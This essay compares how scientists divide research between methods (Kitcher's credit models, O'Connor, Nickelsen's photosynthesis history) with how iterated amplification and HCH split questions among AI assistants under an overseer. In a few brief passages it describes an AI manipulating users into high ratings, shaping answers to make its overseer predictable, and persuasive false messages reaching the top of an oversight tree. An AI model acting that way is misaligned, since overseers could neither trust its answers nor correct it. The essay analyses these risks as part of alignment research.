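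A few misplaced scientists may barely reduce a community's chance of success. If 2 of Kitcher's 20 chemists work on crystallography when they should be building models, the chance falls from 0.785 to 0.773. Disagreement about projects' prospects is therefore a weaker objection than ignorance of colleagues' choices, which can leave a project with no one working on it. When Muldoon and Weisberg combined the two, a little ignorance made the effects of disagreement worse, but the allocation improved when ignorance was more severe, because some scientists wrongly thought the harder project was easy and went to work on it. Muldoon and Weisberg find nothing epistemically interesting in this improvement, since the errors just happened to cancel.

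Knowing less about one's colleagues can be an advantage, though, when scientists are weighing evidence for rival hypotheses. Weisberg describes simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists try to settle questions such as whether acid or bacteria cause peptic ulcers. They run noisy experiments and share the data with connected colleagues. Communities where each scientist was connected to only two neighbours reached the truth more often than those where everyone saw all the data, but in groups of ten they took about five times as long to reach it. So better communication could help credit-seekers see how many rivals they have, but also make the community settle too quickly on the wrong answer.

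### When scientists disagree about what counts as success

Kitcher's chemists agree on what they are looking for and would all recognise it. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, point out that a prize makes sense only given a shared standard like this, which determines what problems matter, what counts as a solution and how large the reward should be. But fields often contain several standards, each with its own techniques, conferences and puzzles.

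De Langhe and Greiff compare these standards to computer operating systems. A new system may be excellent and still fail, because most people already own machines that run the old system and programmers write software for the old system. Similarly, a scientist who changes standards has to learn new techniques and get to know a new community. She also benefits from having many colleagues who share her standard, since they are the people who find her problems important. Scientists with the same standard may compete for a prize, but they all benefit when more people join, because recognition, funding and posts grow with the group.

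This can undo the effect of Kitcher's lottery, in which the n users of a method share its chance of success, P(n). If the prize grows in proportion to n, each scientist's expected credit is proportional to P(n) rather than P(n)/n. Credit-seekers then crowd together just as Kitcher's truth-seekers did.

Recognition need not grow that fast, and De Langhe and Greiff admit that their analogy with software is imperfect. They still conclude that results about competition under a single standard do not carry over to competition between standards. Credit may divide scientists well enough between crystallography and model-building when they agree on what a structure is, but it may do little for a small school that wants to ask a different question.

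### Mavericks, followers and their students

In another family of models, scientists follow simple search habits instead of calculating credit. Weisberg and Muldoon represent research on a topic as a landscape in which each patch is an approach, in Weisberg's narrow sense, and its height is the scientific significance of what a competent scientist would learn there. Scientists know the height of their own patch, remember where they have been and can learn what nearby colleagues found, but they cannot see the whole landscape. A developmental psychologist studying pretend play, for example, might repeat an earlier experiment, then change the children's ages or the toys they use and see whether the results become more interesting.

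In these models, "followers" prefer patches that colleagues have already explored, while "mavericks" avoid them. Nickelsen (2021), in *Cooperative Division of Cognitive Labour*, reports Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion that a mixed community does best, with mavericks breaking new ground and followers clearing up the details. Thoma (2015) similarly used landscape models to argue that having some innovative scientists may improve a whole community's results.

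In these models, effort spreads out because researchers differ in temperament, and nobody has to know what every colleague is doing. But something has to keep the mavericks in the profession. Nickelsen asks whether they would get their work published. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, studied the related problem of whether they would train any students.

Her model starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be cautious or risk-taking. A cautious laboratory succeeds in 80 per cent of its projects and earns one unit of credit for each success. Risk-taking laboratories earn more from a success but succeed less often, and some are much better at risky projects than others. In each round, an old laboratory closes and a student from a laboratory with a lot of credit opens a new one. Nobody decides to take more or less risk, so credit has its effect by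 determining whose students get jobs.

This can favour the risk-takers. With one of O'Connor's settings, the average risk-taking laboratory succeeds in only about 12 per cent of its projects, so a success would have to bring about seven times as much credit as a cautious one for that laboratory to keep up with cautious laboratories. The best risk-taking laboratories succeed in 38 per cent and can keep up if a success brings just over twice as much. Jobs go to the students of the most successful laboratories, so a few very successful risk-takers can place many students while most of the others place none. Fierce competition for jobs strengthens this effect.

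The advantage of risky work depends on students inheriting their supervisor's success. A student who learns to document new species of newt can go on documenting them, but a student whose supervisor had one revolutionary idea may never have one. When O'Connor made success in risky work hard to pass on, selection favored safer work. A community could reward its mavericks generously and still have fewer of them each generation. O'Connor presents this as a possible explanation for conservative science, but her simulations do not measure how much of that conservatism comes from hiring.

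### How photosynthesis researchers divided the work

Nickelsen looked for Kitcher's division of labour in the history of photosynthesis research and found something similar. In the nineteenth century, chemists knew that plants use light to turn carbon dioxide and water into carbohydrates and oxygen, but not how. Justus von Liebig suggested in 1843 that plants convert carbon dioxide into a series of organic acids, and these into carbohydrates. In 1870 Adolf von Baeyer proposed that chlorophyll binds the carbon dioxide, which light then reduces to formaldehyde in one large step. By 1918 chemists had published several more models, many of which recombined pieces of earlier ones.

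These were rival approaches to one question, and a planner would have been pleased to see so many. But according to Nickelsen, none of the chemists had chosen an inferior approach in hope of a larger reward. Most of them weren't racing to explain photosynthesis. Baeyer was studying condensation reactions and used photosynthesis to illustrate one kind. Georg Bredig worked on catalysts and thought that chlorophyll might be one. They applied the skills they already had to an important problem, published a paper or two and went back to their main work.

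Credit may still have played some part, since Nickelsen says that a brief contribution offered the prospect of reward for little effort. But the chemists didn't need credit as a reason to leave a crowded method, because they had started in different lines of research.

The variety was useful, but the models differed less than their number suggests, and having several models offers little protection against a mistake they all share. Bredig correctly proposed that plants split water, but almost everyone ignored him. The other chemists kept building on Baeyer's idea that carbohydrates form from formaldehyde, even though formaldehyde is poisonous to cells and nobody had ever detected it in a plant.

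By the middle of the twentieth century, photosynthesis research had an established community of perhaps a hundred people. Robert Hill, who had previously worked on blood pigments, studied plant pigments. The physicist James Franck worked on the physical foundations, and Robert Emerson measured how efficiently algae use light. Much of this was a division of the problem into parts, though on a map of the field it would look like Kitcher's division of labour. Franck's theory of the photochemistry and Emerson's measurements were not rival answers to the same question, and each man needed the other's expertise. They shared data before publication and criticised one another constructively, which Nickelsen attributes to the difficulty of the problem rather than to altruism.

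Around 1960, several of these lines of work led to the same unexpected conclusion, that photosynthesis involves two separate light reactions. Nickelsen argues that this agreement increased everyone's reward, because the result was much more convincing when different methods supported it. Under a strict priority rule, the groups would have been competing for a single reward. Some scientists did quarrel, and Emerson and the physiologist Otto Warburg had a fierce dispute about efficiency, but the community as a whole does not fit a model in which one person's credit is always another's loss.

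Nickelsen also doubts Kitcher's own example. James Watson and Francis Crick chose model-building because they lacked the skills for crystallography, not because they had weighed the two and found model-building less crowded. Their model relied on X-ray data that, in Nickelsen's words, they "had stolen from Rosalind Franklin". Kitcher's two separate return functions cannot represent the crystallographers' contribution to the model-builders' success.

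This field's history shows that differences in training can produce a wide range of approaches, which is the route Viola favours. A single field's history cannot show how often credit spreads scientists across approaches in the way Kitcher described.

### Why nobody wins by checking

The priority rule gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first, so a scientist who repeats a published experiment is too late to earn it. Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the rule systematically discourages replication, and that Kitcher's and Strevens's favourable view of it depends on strong assumptions about how reliable published findings are.

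Strevens defended the priority rule by arguing that later successes add little. This is reasonable for a structure that anyone can see is correct, but much less reasonable for a noisy experiment. Suppose one hypothesis in ten in a field is true, and experiments confirm 80 per cent of the true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false ones. A hypothesis then has a 64 per cent chance of being true after one positive result, and a 97 per cent chance after an independent second one. The second result is very useful to the community, but the priority rule gives the scientist who produced it almost no credit.

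The rule also discourages researchers from checking their own work. Suppose that one of Kitcher's 15 crystallographers has found what looks like the structure and could spend a twentieth of the available time checking it. If the method works, there is a 13 per cent chance that one of the 14 others will publish first. With only 4 others, the chance would be 4 per cent. A crowded race therefore gives her more reason to publish at once, particularly if she expects nobody to repeat her work.

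Scientists sometimes replicate results out of ambition. A chemist may repeat a result because her next project depends on it, or because she hopes to become known for overturning it. But these motives lead scientists to check results that are useful or vulnerable to attack, and many findings are neither. If a field checks those as well, it is probably because scientists care whether they are true or because someone pays for the checking. The priority rule also does not easily explain why the photosynthesis researchers showed unpublished data to the people most able to use it against them.

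## How amplification breaks up and assigns a question

In amplification, the assistants work on whatever questions the overseer writes. They have no prize to compete for, so none of them leaves a crowded method for one with better odds or publishes early to beat a colleague.

### From a question to a trained assistant

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the overseer asks the assistant a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before writing the next subquestion, and then answers the original question.

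Training then makes this slow procedure fast. A second model learns from records of the overseer's decisions to predict which subquestions the overseer would ask and how they would combine the answers. This model can produce far more questions and answers than a person would have time for. The assistant trains on them and learns to directly answer questions that used to take several subquestions. The improved assistant then helps with harder questions. In practice these steps all run at once, and the overseer keeps answering some questions because the second model has to learn how they would respond to the assistant's changing answers.

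One of the test tasks amounts to repeating the same shuffle of 64 cards and asking where a particular card ends up. The overseer can look up the result of a single shuffle. To find where a card goes after 16 shuffles, the overseer asks the assistant where it goes after 8, and then where a card in that new position goes after 8 more. At first the assistant answers at random, but the overseer can work out 2 or 3 shuffles by looking them up. Once the assistant has learned to copy those answers, the overseer can use it for 4 to 7 shuffles, then for 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

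The overseer splits each question only once, so the full tree of subquestions never exists at one time. The assistant answers the subquestions using what it learned earlier, without splitting them further. Mistakes in those answers carry over into the overseer's answer. If the assistant gets 8-shuffle questions right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its answers to both halves of a 16-shuffle question will be right only about 90 per cent of the time.

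Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained assistant may solve the task in a completely different way from the overseer, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. But it still learns from answers the overseer got by splitting the task, so if the split leads to a wrong answer, the assistant learns it.

### Copies of one person

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses "imitative amplification" to mean the version in which the assistant learns by copying the overseer and their helpers. If this worked perfectly, the assistant would answer every question exactly as the overseer would with the assistant's help. Paul Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. If everyone asked two subquestions, there would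 be 1,024 copies at the tenth level.

Nobody could build HCH, since according to Hubinger it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. It is an idealised version of the judgement a person would reach with unlimited help from perfect copies of themselves, so it keeps that person's habits and blind spots. For example, someone who would never think of building a model of a molecule would not get the idea just by having a thousand copies.

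The designers want assistants with no stake in the outcome because amplification is for questions whose answers people can't easily check. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise users' satisfaction might learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings. An assistant that earned credit whenever the overseer used its answer would have a similar reason to be persuasive. The overseer asked because they didn't know the answer, so they would be badly placed to notice if the assistant misled them. An assistant that only imitates doesn't have this incentive.

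Hubinger describes the ideal assistant as "myopic", meaning that it chooses its answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores their consequences. An assistant that cared about consequences might give simpler and less useful answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict. Training by imitation does not guarantee myopia, so Hubinger's proposal adds regular inspections by a person working with an earlier version of the model. Christiano and colleagues expect many applications to replace imitation with a reward learned from the overseer's judgements. The assistant would then seek the overseer's approval, but it still wouldn't compete with other assistants.

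### The molecule in a tree

Suppose the overseer is one of Kitcher's chemists, who give X-ray crystallography a 0.6 chance of being able to find the molecule's structure and model-building 0.3. The overseer might naturally write these subquestions:

- How can we grow a crystal that is good enough to photograph?
- What do the photographs show about the molecule's size and repeating units?
  - How far apart are the spots on each photograph?
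  - Which spots are due to faults in the crystal?
- Which bonding patterns do these measurements rule out?
- Which of the remaining patterns fits best?

An assistant could measure the spots perfectly without considering whether to build models instead. Its question is already about the photographs, and under factored cognition the assistant may not know what they are for. The overseer chose the method by writing the first subquestion, and every later question is based on that choice. More assistants may do the crystallography better, but they can't raise the chance of success above 0.6.

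The overseer can still change course, because they read each answer before asking the next question. If the first assistant reports that the molecule won't crystallise, the overseer can use the remaining questions on models. This only works if the overseer can see the failure and has questions left. If the photographs seemed to fit a wrong structure, the overseer would have no reason to change course.

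The overseer could also bring in a second approach at the start by asking which methods might reveal the structure and giving some subquestions to each. This leaves fewer subquestions for crystallography, and the overseer has to think to ask. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated assistant could eventually help choose the subquestions, so the idea might come from the assistant.

Alternatively, the designers could run the whole tree several times. If the overseer's stand-in always reasons the same way, it will choose crystallography every time, as Kitcher's truth-seekers did. If its choices vary and it picks model-building one time in ten, there is about a 41 per cent chance that at least one of five runs will build models. Repeating a question lower in the tree takes less computation, but only gives the overseer more opinions about the same photographs.

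The overseer could also ask an assistant to challenge the plan. If asked what might be wrong with the photographs, the assistant will probably write about photographs. To object to crystallography itself, it has to know that the goal is to find the molecule's structure, which is more context than factored cognition would normally give it. Debate, another way of overseeing AI systems, includes such challenges by having the systems defend opposing answers.

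### Who chose the split in the experiments

The main experiments tested whether people or models could solve problems in pieces at all, and did not test a choice between methods like this one.

Christiano and colleagues used five artificial tasks, including the shuffling problem and finding the shortest route through a network. A hand-written algorithm replaced the human overseer. The assistant learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers chose one way of splitting each task and did not compare it with another. They say the results do not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

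The route-finding algorithm does compare two answers to the same subquestion, but both belong to the same way of splitting the problem. It asks the assistant for the first step of the route, then gets another candidate by either repeating the question or picking a neighbouring point at random. If both are possible first steps, it keeps the one that seems closer.

In the autumn of 2018, Ought put people in the assistants' place in a relay where programmers took ten-minute turns at math problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report that 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Together they spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, although they spread their time very unevenly.

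The players chose the subtasks as they went, by leaving notes for whoever came next. One player remembered making the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On other problems, reading what earlier players had tried took the whole ten minutes. The longest chain had 41 players, and one wrong line of code survived to the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes. Players could start again with a different method, but nobody was assigned to do so. Goldhaber and Evans warn that they made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and that players might have improved with practice.

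In its next experiment, which looked more like a tree, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together judge the whole. An expert read a film review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review rated the steps separately, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

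The judges' ratings classified 69 per cent of the 49 claims correctly, compared with 55 per cent when judges saw only the claim. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent. Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and three other settings gave between 55 and 67 per cent, so the improvement is fragile.

The first expert chose how to split each argument, and nobody built an argument for the opposite claim. The second expert came closest, but could reply only with quotations. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually glad that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. No quotation could show that the evidence for the claim was missing, and the judges didn't notice. Overlooking missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine false claims that the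 judges accepted in Ought's detailed analysis.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, split their task by a fixed rule. They cut books into short passages, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise each passage, and then had it summarise the summaries until one was left. Their version of GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, but this method let it summarise books of hundreds of thousands of words. About 5 per cent of its summaries were as good as those written by people. Many of the model's summaries left out important details or missed the broader context.

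Each summary was a separate training task, and no reward passed from one to another. Training could therefore make a passage's summary useful for the final one only indirectly, by teaching the model what a good summary looked like. Wu and colleagues varied how much earlier material the model saw, but always divided the book in the order of the text. A competing split might have followed each character through the whole book.

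In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), Ought's developers divided a task by hand, tried it on questions with known answers, found the step that was failing and rewrote it. For example, a program for identifying the placebo in a medical trial might first find the relevant section of the paper and then look for the placebo there. If that failed, the developers could have the program list the paper's experiments first and then ask about each one. Accuracy on this task rose from 25 per cent with a simpler program to 65 per cent. It rose from 53 to 70 per cent for judging whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent for questions about language-processing research.

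So these developers did try alternative splits, but one after another, and they could tell which was better because they had the correct answers, which an overseer with a new question doesn't have. Reppert and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that language models still got the overall question wrong about 40 per cent of the time when they answered every subquestion correctly.

### Wentworth's objection

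The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks poor results like the relay's were predictable, because people are generally bad at dividing up intellectual work. He made the argument deliberately one-sided and said it was harsher than his considered view. He argues that companies struggle to divide such work well even though they have strong financial reasons to do so. Suppose a business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects them to write a worse contract together than an owner who was also a lawyer would write alone. He says he has seen the same problem with product designers and engineers.

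An engineer who shared his doubts described hardware projects in which the best way to fix a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm. An assistant assigned only to fix the laser would be unlikely to suggest this. The engineer's teams found such solutions because people kept explaining their work to one another and understood much more of the project than their own part.

Christiano and colleagues had already given part of a reply. Several copies of an assistant can work together inefficiently as long as they do slightly better than one copy, because training can build on any improvement. They can also work one after another if a task is hard to do in parallel.

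Other defenders of amplification point out that all the copies are the same model, so designers need to work out how to coordinate them well only once, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee. Wentworth accepted this difference, but thought that if so much depended on it, researchers should be testing such procedures on people now. Defenders also argue that amplification could eventually imitate organisations far larger than any company. Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow. The two sides also disagree about how many of a company's problems come from people seeking credit.

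Ought's experiments had poor results, but ten-minute turns and a small number of people made the test very hard. The results therefore do not show that large trees would fail, though they provide no evidence that large trees would succeed either.

The point about efficiency answers the complaint that dividing work is wasteful well, but it answers the laser example less well. The assistants could get slightly better at fixing the laser in every round of training without anyone thinking of changing the algorithm. Hubinger similarly worries that a tree of people may be unable to reproduce a flash of insight that one person has while thinking about a whole problem. He adds that amplification only needs the people whose work the model learns from to be good at breaking up problems.

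### Which tasks divide well

More recent work tries to identify which tasks are worth dividing. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, concludes that splits designed by people suit tasks with a known procedure, such as software development, which moves through design, coding and testing. A fixed list of steps saves the model from planning and makes its results more consistent, but adapts badly to unusual cases. Crystallography has a well-known procedure, so it would probably divide well. Finding a new method might not, so an overseer who prefers questions that divide neatly could favour established methods for that reason alone.

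One way to avoid a fixed list is to choose how to split each task individually. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) does this, and on five benchmarks it averaged between 1.14 and 2.31 model calls per question. At the lowest average, at most about one question in seven used a second call. When the system does write out subtasks, it notes which ones depend on others and gives the model the original question along with each subtask. This abandons the idea that workers needn't know the big picture. In such a system, an assistant measuring spots on a photograph could at least see that the aim was to find the molecule's structure.

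Coordination also takes extra computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single AI agents with groups, including groups whose members report to a central coordinator. In a group with a coordinator, the number of model calls grows with the number of agents multiplied by the number of rounds. Dividing a task among agents is therefore worthwhile only if the task divides well enough to justify the extra calls.

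Dividing a question cannot supply facts that no assistant has. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, a 2026 paper, reports in its full title that splitting questions still "Helps Models Say 'I Don't Know'". This could help an overseer, because an assistant that admits it can't interpret the photographs gives the overseer a reason to try models.

The main experiments in that paper used splits that people had checked. In a separate test, the large open model Qwen2.5-72B produced usable splits of its own in most cases, which suggests that strong models can take over much of the overseer's work of writing subquestions. But the test judged these splits partly by how closely they matched a reference list of steps, and a model can match such a list well without being good at thinking of a rival approach.

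In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual roles. A model divided up tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to people. With this help, the majority answers of groups of three people were correct 64.5 per cent of the time, up from 62.5 per cent without it. But on questions the model got wrong alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with its help. On one set of questions, the model filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The study compared groups of ratings and did not establish that the help caused the differences.

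In another part of the study, a model gave people up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification, without indicating its preferred answer. When that answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one 11 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 16 per cent on another. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The tasks were short, and choosing between research methods may be different. Still, an overseer who asked for alternatives to crystallography could read a good case for building models and choose crystallography anyway.

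## Whether an overseer who assigns work can match the spread that credit produces

An overseer who prefers crystallography can still tell some assistants to build models. If the overseer knows what each method can achieve, giving orders should spread the work better than offering a prize.

### The case for assignment

Viola separates how scientists should ideally divide themselves among methods from what could get them to do so. A planner who can give orders only has to work out the ideal division. The planner could place Kitcher's 20 chemists one at a time, assigning each to the method where that chemist would add most to the community's chance of success. The first four do crystallography. The fifth would add 0.049 there but 0.054 as the only model-builder, so she builds models. The planner then alternates between the methods and ends at the community optimum of 12 crystallographers and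 8 model-builders, who have a 0.785 chance of success. Competition for credit leads to 15 crystallographers and 5 model-builders, who have a 0.760 chance.

Assigning work helps even more when a method needs a minimum number of workers. The 40 chemists whose methods each needed 10 people all stayed in crystallography because none of them would switch by themselves. A planner can move 10 of them to model building at once and raise the community's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9.

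The chemists could manage this without a planner if they all cared about the community's success. Kitcher calls scientists "altruistically rational" if they are willing to work on a theory they think inferior when this helps the community reach its goal. He says they should agree in advance that any one of them may have to do this. Forty such chemists would leave crystallography one by one. Because crystallography has 30 more people than it can use, the first to leave does not lower its chance of success, and she adds 0.008 to the community's chance. She also roughly halves her own chance of the prize, but this would not deter her because she cares about the community's success instead.

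Kitcher concedes that this ideal of rationality is even more "bloodless" than the one historians and sociologists had criticised. It is a lot to expect of chemists, but it is close to what Christiano and colleagues assume about copies of an AI system. If that assumption holds, assistants without ambitions can still divide themselves among methods, as long as they know the methods' prospects and what the other assistants are doing.

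### What the planner has to know

Kitcher gives his philosopher-monarch "an unerring eye" for the merits of theories, which no real overseer has. Suppose the planner underestimates the ceiling for model-building, which is actually 0.3, but gets everything else right. The table shows how the planner would divide the chemists, and how credit-seeking chemists would divide themselves if they all made the same mistake. Each split lists the number of crystallographers first.

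| Estimated ceiling for model-building | Planner's split | Real chance of success | Credit-seekers' split | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (correct) | 12 and 8 | 0.785 | 15 and 5 | 0.760 |
| 0.2 | 13 and 7 | 0.781 | 18 and 2 | 0.683 |
| 0.1 | 14 and 6 | 0.773 | 20 and 0 | 0.589 |
| 0.05 | 16 and 4 | 0.741 | 20 and 0 | 0.589 |
| 0.01 | 20 and 0 | 0.589 | 20 and 0 | 0.589 |

The planner can be quite wrong without doing much harm. Credit-seekers give up on model-building once they put its ceiling below about 0.16, but the planner keeps at least one person on it until the estimate falls below about 0.013. The planner compares the first model-builder with the twentieth crystallographer, who adds almost nothing, while a credit-seeker compares model-building with an equal share of crystallography's prospects, which is worth much more. The planner can also misjudge k, which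 measures how quickly the methods respond to extra workers. If the planner thinks k is 0.1 when it is 0.2, the split is 13 and 7, which is nearly as good as the best one.

At an estimate of 0.01, though, the planner sends all 20 chemists to crystallography, and their chance of success falls to 0.589. A prize would not help, since chemists who shared the estimate would all make the same choice. But if five of the 20 disagreed with the planner and built models anyway, the chance would return to 0.760. Even one dissenter would raise it to 0.641. Dissenters would only need to think model-building was worth trying and be free to try it.

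An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 30 may sound unlikely, but the effect is the same when nobody has thought of the method. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists, both individually and as whole communities, have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives to the theories they held, so competition doesn't guarantee that someone will think of the method either. But a planner who works from a list of methods can assign people only to the methods on that list.

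For rival theories, the planner needs to know different things. In Kitcher's model, the theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true. The community gains u₁ if everyone has worked on the true theory, loses u₁ if everyone has worked on the false one, and gains a smaller amount u₂ if it divides and the dispute is settled. If p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it, dividing is better when

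p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

In the example of the chemists of 1787, q₁ − q₂ is only 0.02, so the planner should divide the chemists unless p or u₂ is tiny. If the planner put the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, the difference would be 0.8, and dividing them would make sense only if p were above 0.8 and u₂ nearly as large as u₁. Kitcher applies the model only to theories that are about equally probable. Applied beyond such cases, it suggests that a planner who was wrongly confident that continents could not move would have seen little reason to give drift a proper trial, even though the inequality is correct.

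### What still divides identical copies

Scientists may spread across competing methods because they want credit, because they judge the methods differently, or because someone has told them where to work. Scientists seeking credit and overseers assigning work both rely on someone's estimate of each method's prospects. If the prevailing estimate is badly wrong, scientists are likely to keep working on the neglected method only if some of them disagree with that estimate.

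Identical copies don't have those differences. If the overseer puts model-building at 0.01, a copy with the same information will too. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) describes a milder version of this problem in management. It compares two managers who each choose their own successor with a senior manager who chooses both. When the senior manager chooses, it is more likely that both new managers are competent, and also more likely that neither is. The paper concludes that if average performance were the same, a society that dislikes risk should let each manager choose. The problem is more severe in HCH, the idealised tree made of copies of one person, because the choice of that person fills every position.

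Credit could still divide identical copies between the two methods. Suppose 20 copies choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices and wants the best chance of the prize. The first nine choose crystallography and the tenth builds models. After all 20 have chosen, 15 are doing crystallography and 5 are building models, which is the usual split.

If the copies all choose at once by the same fixed rule, they all choose the same method. But they could choose at random, each building models with a probability of about 0.23. At that probability, both methods offer the same chance of the prize, so no copy has a reason to change its odds. The community's average chance of success is then 0.744, which is lower than 0.760 because the number of model-builders varies each time.

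An overseer can get a better result by telling each copy to build models with a probability of 0.4. This gives an average chance of 0.773, even though the copies never communicate and nobody offers a prize. So copies can split between approaches without credit, as long as someone chooses the 0.4. But an overseer who thinks model-building is nearly hopeless would choose a number close to zero.

### Dai and Wentworth on shared goals

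The chemists in the lottery already know the methods' prospects, so the prize only has to motivate them. In most organisations this knowledge is scattered among many people, and rewards may be one way of collecting it. After John Wentworth criticised amplification, he and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, disagreed about how much this matters.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of an advanced AI system could coordinate much more cheaply than people. Companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than their number. If every copy tried to do what the same person wanted, one organisation could take over much larger parts of the economy.

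In his reply to Wentworth, Dai said that evidence from human institutions might not carry over to HCH, because people have different interests even when most of them are consciously trying to help. He said that economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient depend on conflicting interests, and that most of the inefficiency would disappear without such conflicts. It would then be hard to explain why people work in large firms when they could all be independent contractors. People are also expensive, whereas a tree of copies could add coordinators as needed.

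Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same research. He thought much of the difficulty was working out who or what had contributed to a result. Economists usually treat this as a matter of incentives, but he suspected the information mattered at least as much. A factory's managers use prices to decide what to make with their steel, and they would need that information even if everyone in the economy had the same goals.

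Another participant supported him with the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that someone brought home. The housemates trusted each other to report honestly, but the charge still saved a lot of argument because each person could see what a risk cost the others and decide whether it was worth it. They presumably wanted different things, though, so the example shows that prices can help honest people, but not that they would help people with identical goals.

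Dai did not dispute the example. He replied that when goals differ, people also have a reason to misstate their costs, so some trades that would benefit both sides never happen. He added that if the remaining problem is the work of finding out other people's costs, HCH has unlimited free labour to do it. This seems to favour him in the chemists' case, because a chemist who had found a promising way to build models could tell the planner, who would have no reason to suspect her of exaggerating. But the planner would still have to ask, or the chemist would have to know that the planner was interested.

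Wentworth also thought that well-meaning people could pass bad information up the tree. Suppose someone far down ignores their assigned question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument convinces the person above them, that person passes it on. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive will reach the top, whether or not they are true.

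If everyone in a tree asks two subquestions, there are 1,024 copies at the tenth level. If each has a one in a thousand chance of writing such a message, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does. The message then has to get past ten people. If each independently had an even chance of stopping it, it would reach the top only about once in a thousand times. But the ten are copies of one person, so an argument that convinces one may well convince them all.

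Dai's best point was probably his question about how Wentworth could know that such problems would survive without self-interest, when all the evidence came from human institutions where people want credit. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone tried to game the credit, yet people still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He added that people reflexively conceal evidence against their own answers, and that copies of people would too. Startups are a reasonable test, but this is one person's recollection, and even colleagues who get on well are not copies of each other.

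Another defender of HCH suggested that the overseer could pass a hard question on whole to several teams, who would try different approaches and criticise one another, much as scientists do. Wentworth replied that this depends on the overseer knowing how to set up the teams and what to ask them. An overseer who didn't already know the missing question would not discover it by watching the tree at work. He did think that a society of copies of himself might work well, and he imagined them forming small teams, running discussion forums and offering bounties for solving problems. So he would bring back something like prizes even among people with the same goals, because everyone could learn from the prizes which problems matter.

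Dai was himself fairly sceptical about HCH. He mainly thought Wentworth was too confident and had not explained why shared goals and unlimited labour would not solve the problems of human organisations.

### Approval by every level or by any one sponsor

Dai was right that many economic theories of organisation depend on conflicting interests, but Sah and Stiglitz had already built one that does not. In their model, the evaluators all try to pick good projects and sometimes make mistakes, but how an organisation arranges them still affects which mistakes it makes.

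Suppose an evaluator approves a good idea with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. In a "hierarchy", an idea needs approval from both of two levels, so a bad idea passes with probability 0.09, but a good one passes only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). In a "polyarchy", an idea that one sponsor rejects goes to a second, independent sponsor, and either can adopt it. A good idea then passes with probability 0.91, but a bad one also passes about half the time, with probability 0.51.

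Sah and Stiglitz choose between them by looking at the ideas on which two evaluators disagree. If these are worth pursuing on average, one approval should be enough, and otherwise an idea should need both. With the probabilities above, evaluators disagree about good and bad ideas equally often, 42 per cent of the time, so a disagreement gives no information about an idea's quality. The choice then depends on whether the average unevaluated idea is worth trying. If one idea in ten is good, requiring only one approval is better when the gain from a good idea is more than nine times the loss from a bad one.

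An overseer might let any one assistant start a new approach but ask several to approve its result. One backer is often enough to start, because the time a few assistants spend building models is small compared with the value of finding the molecule's structure. Accepting a wrong structure or a bad transit plan, however, could do far more harm than wasting a few weeks.

An amplification tree resembles the hierarchy when an idea starts near the bottom and anyone above can drop it. An assistant measuring spots on a photograph might suggest building models. If the suggestion has to get past ten people, and each passes it on with probability 0.7, it reaches the top less than 3 per cent of the time. In the tree's ordinary work, someone asks for a measurement and uses the answer. The comparison doesn't apply there because nobody is proposing a project for approval. The tree resembles a polyarchy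 if the overseer asks several assistants separately for new approaches and funds any approach that one of them recommends.

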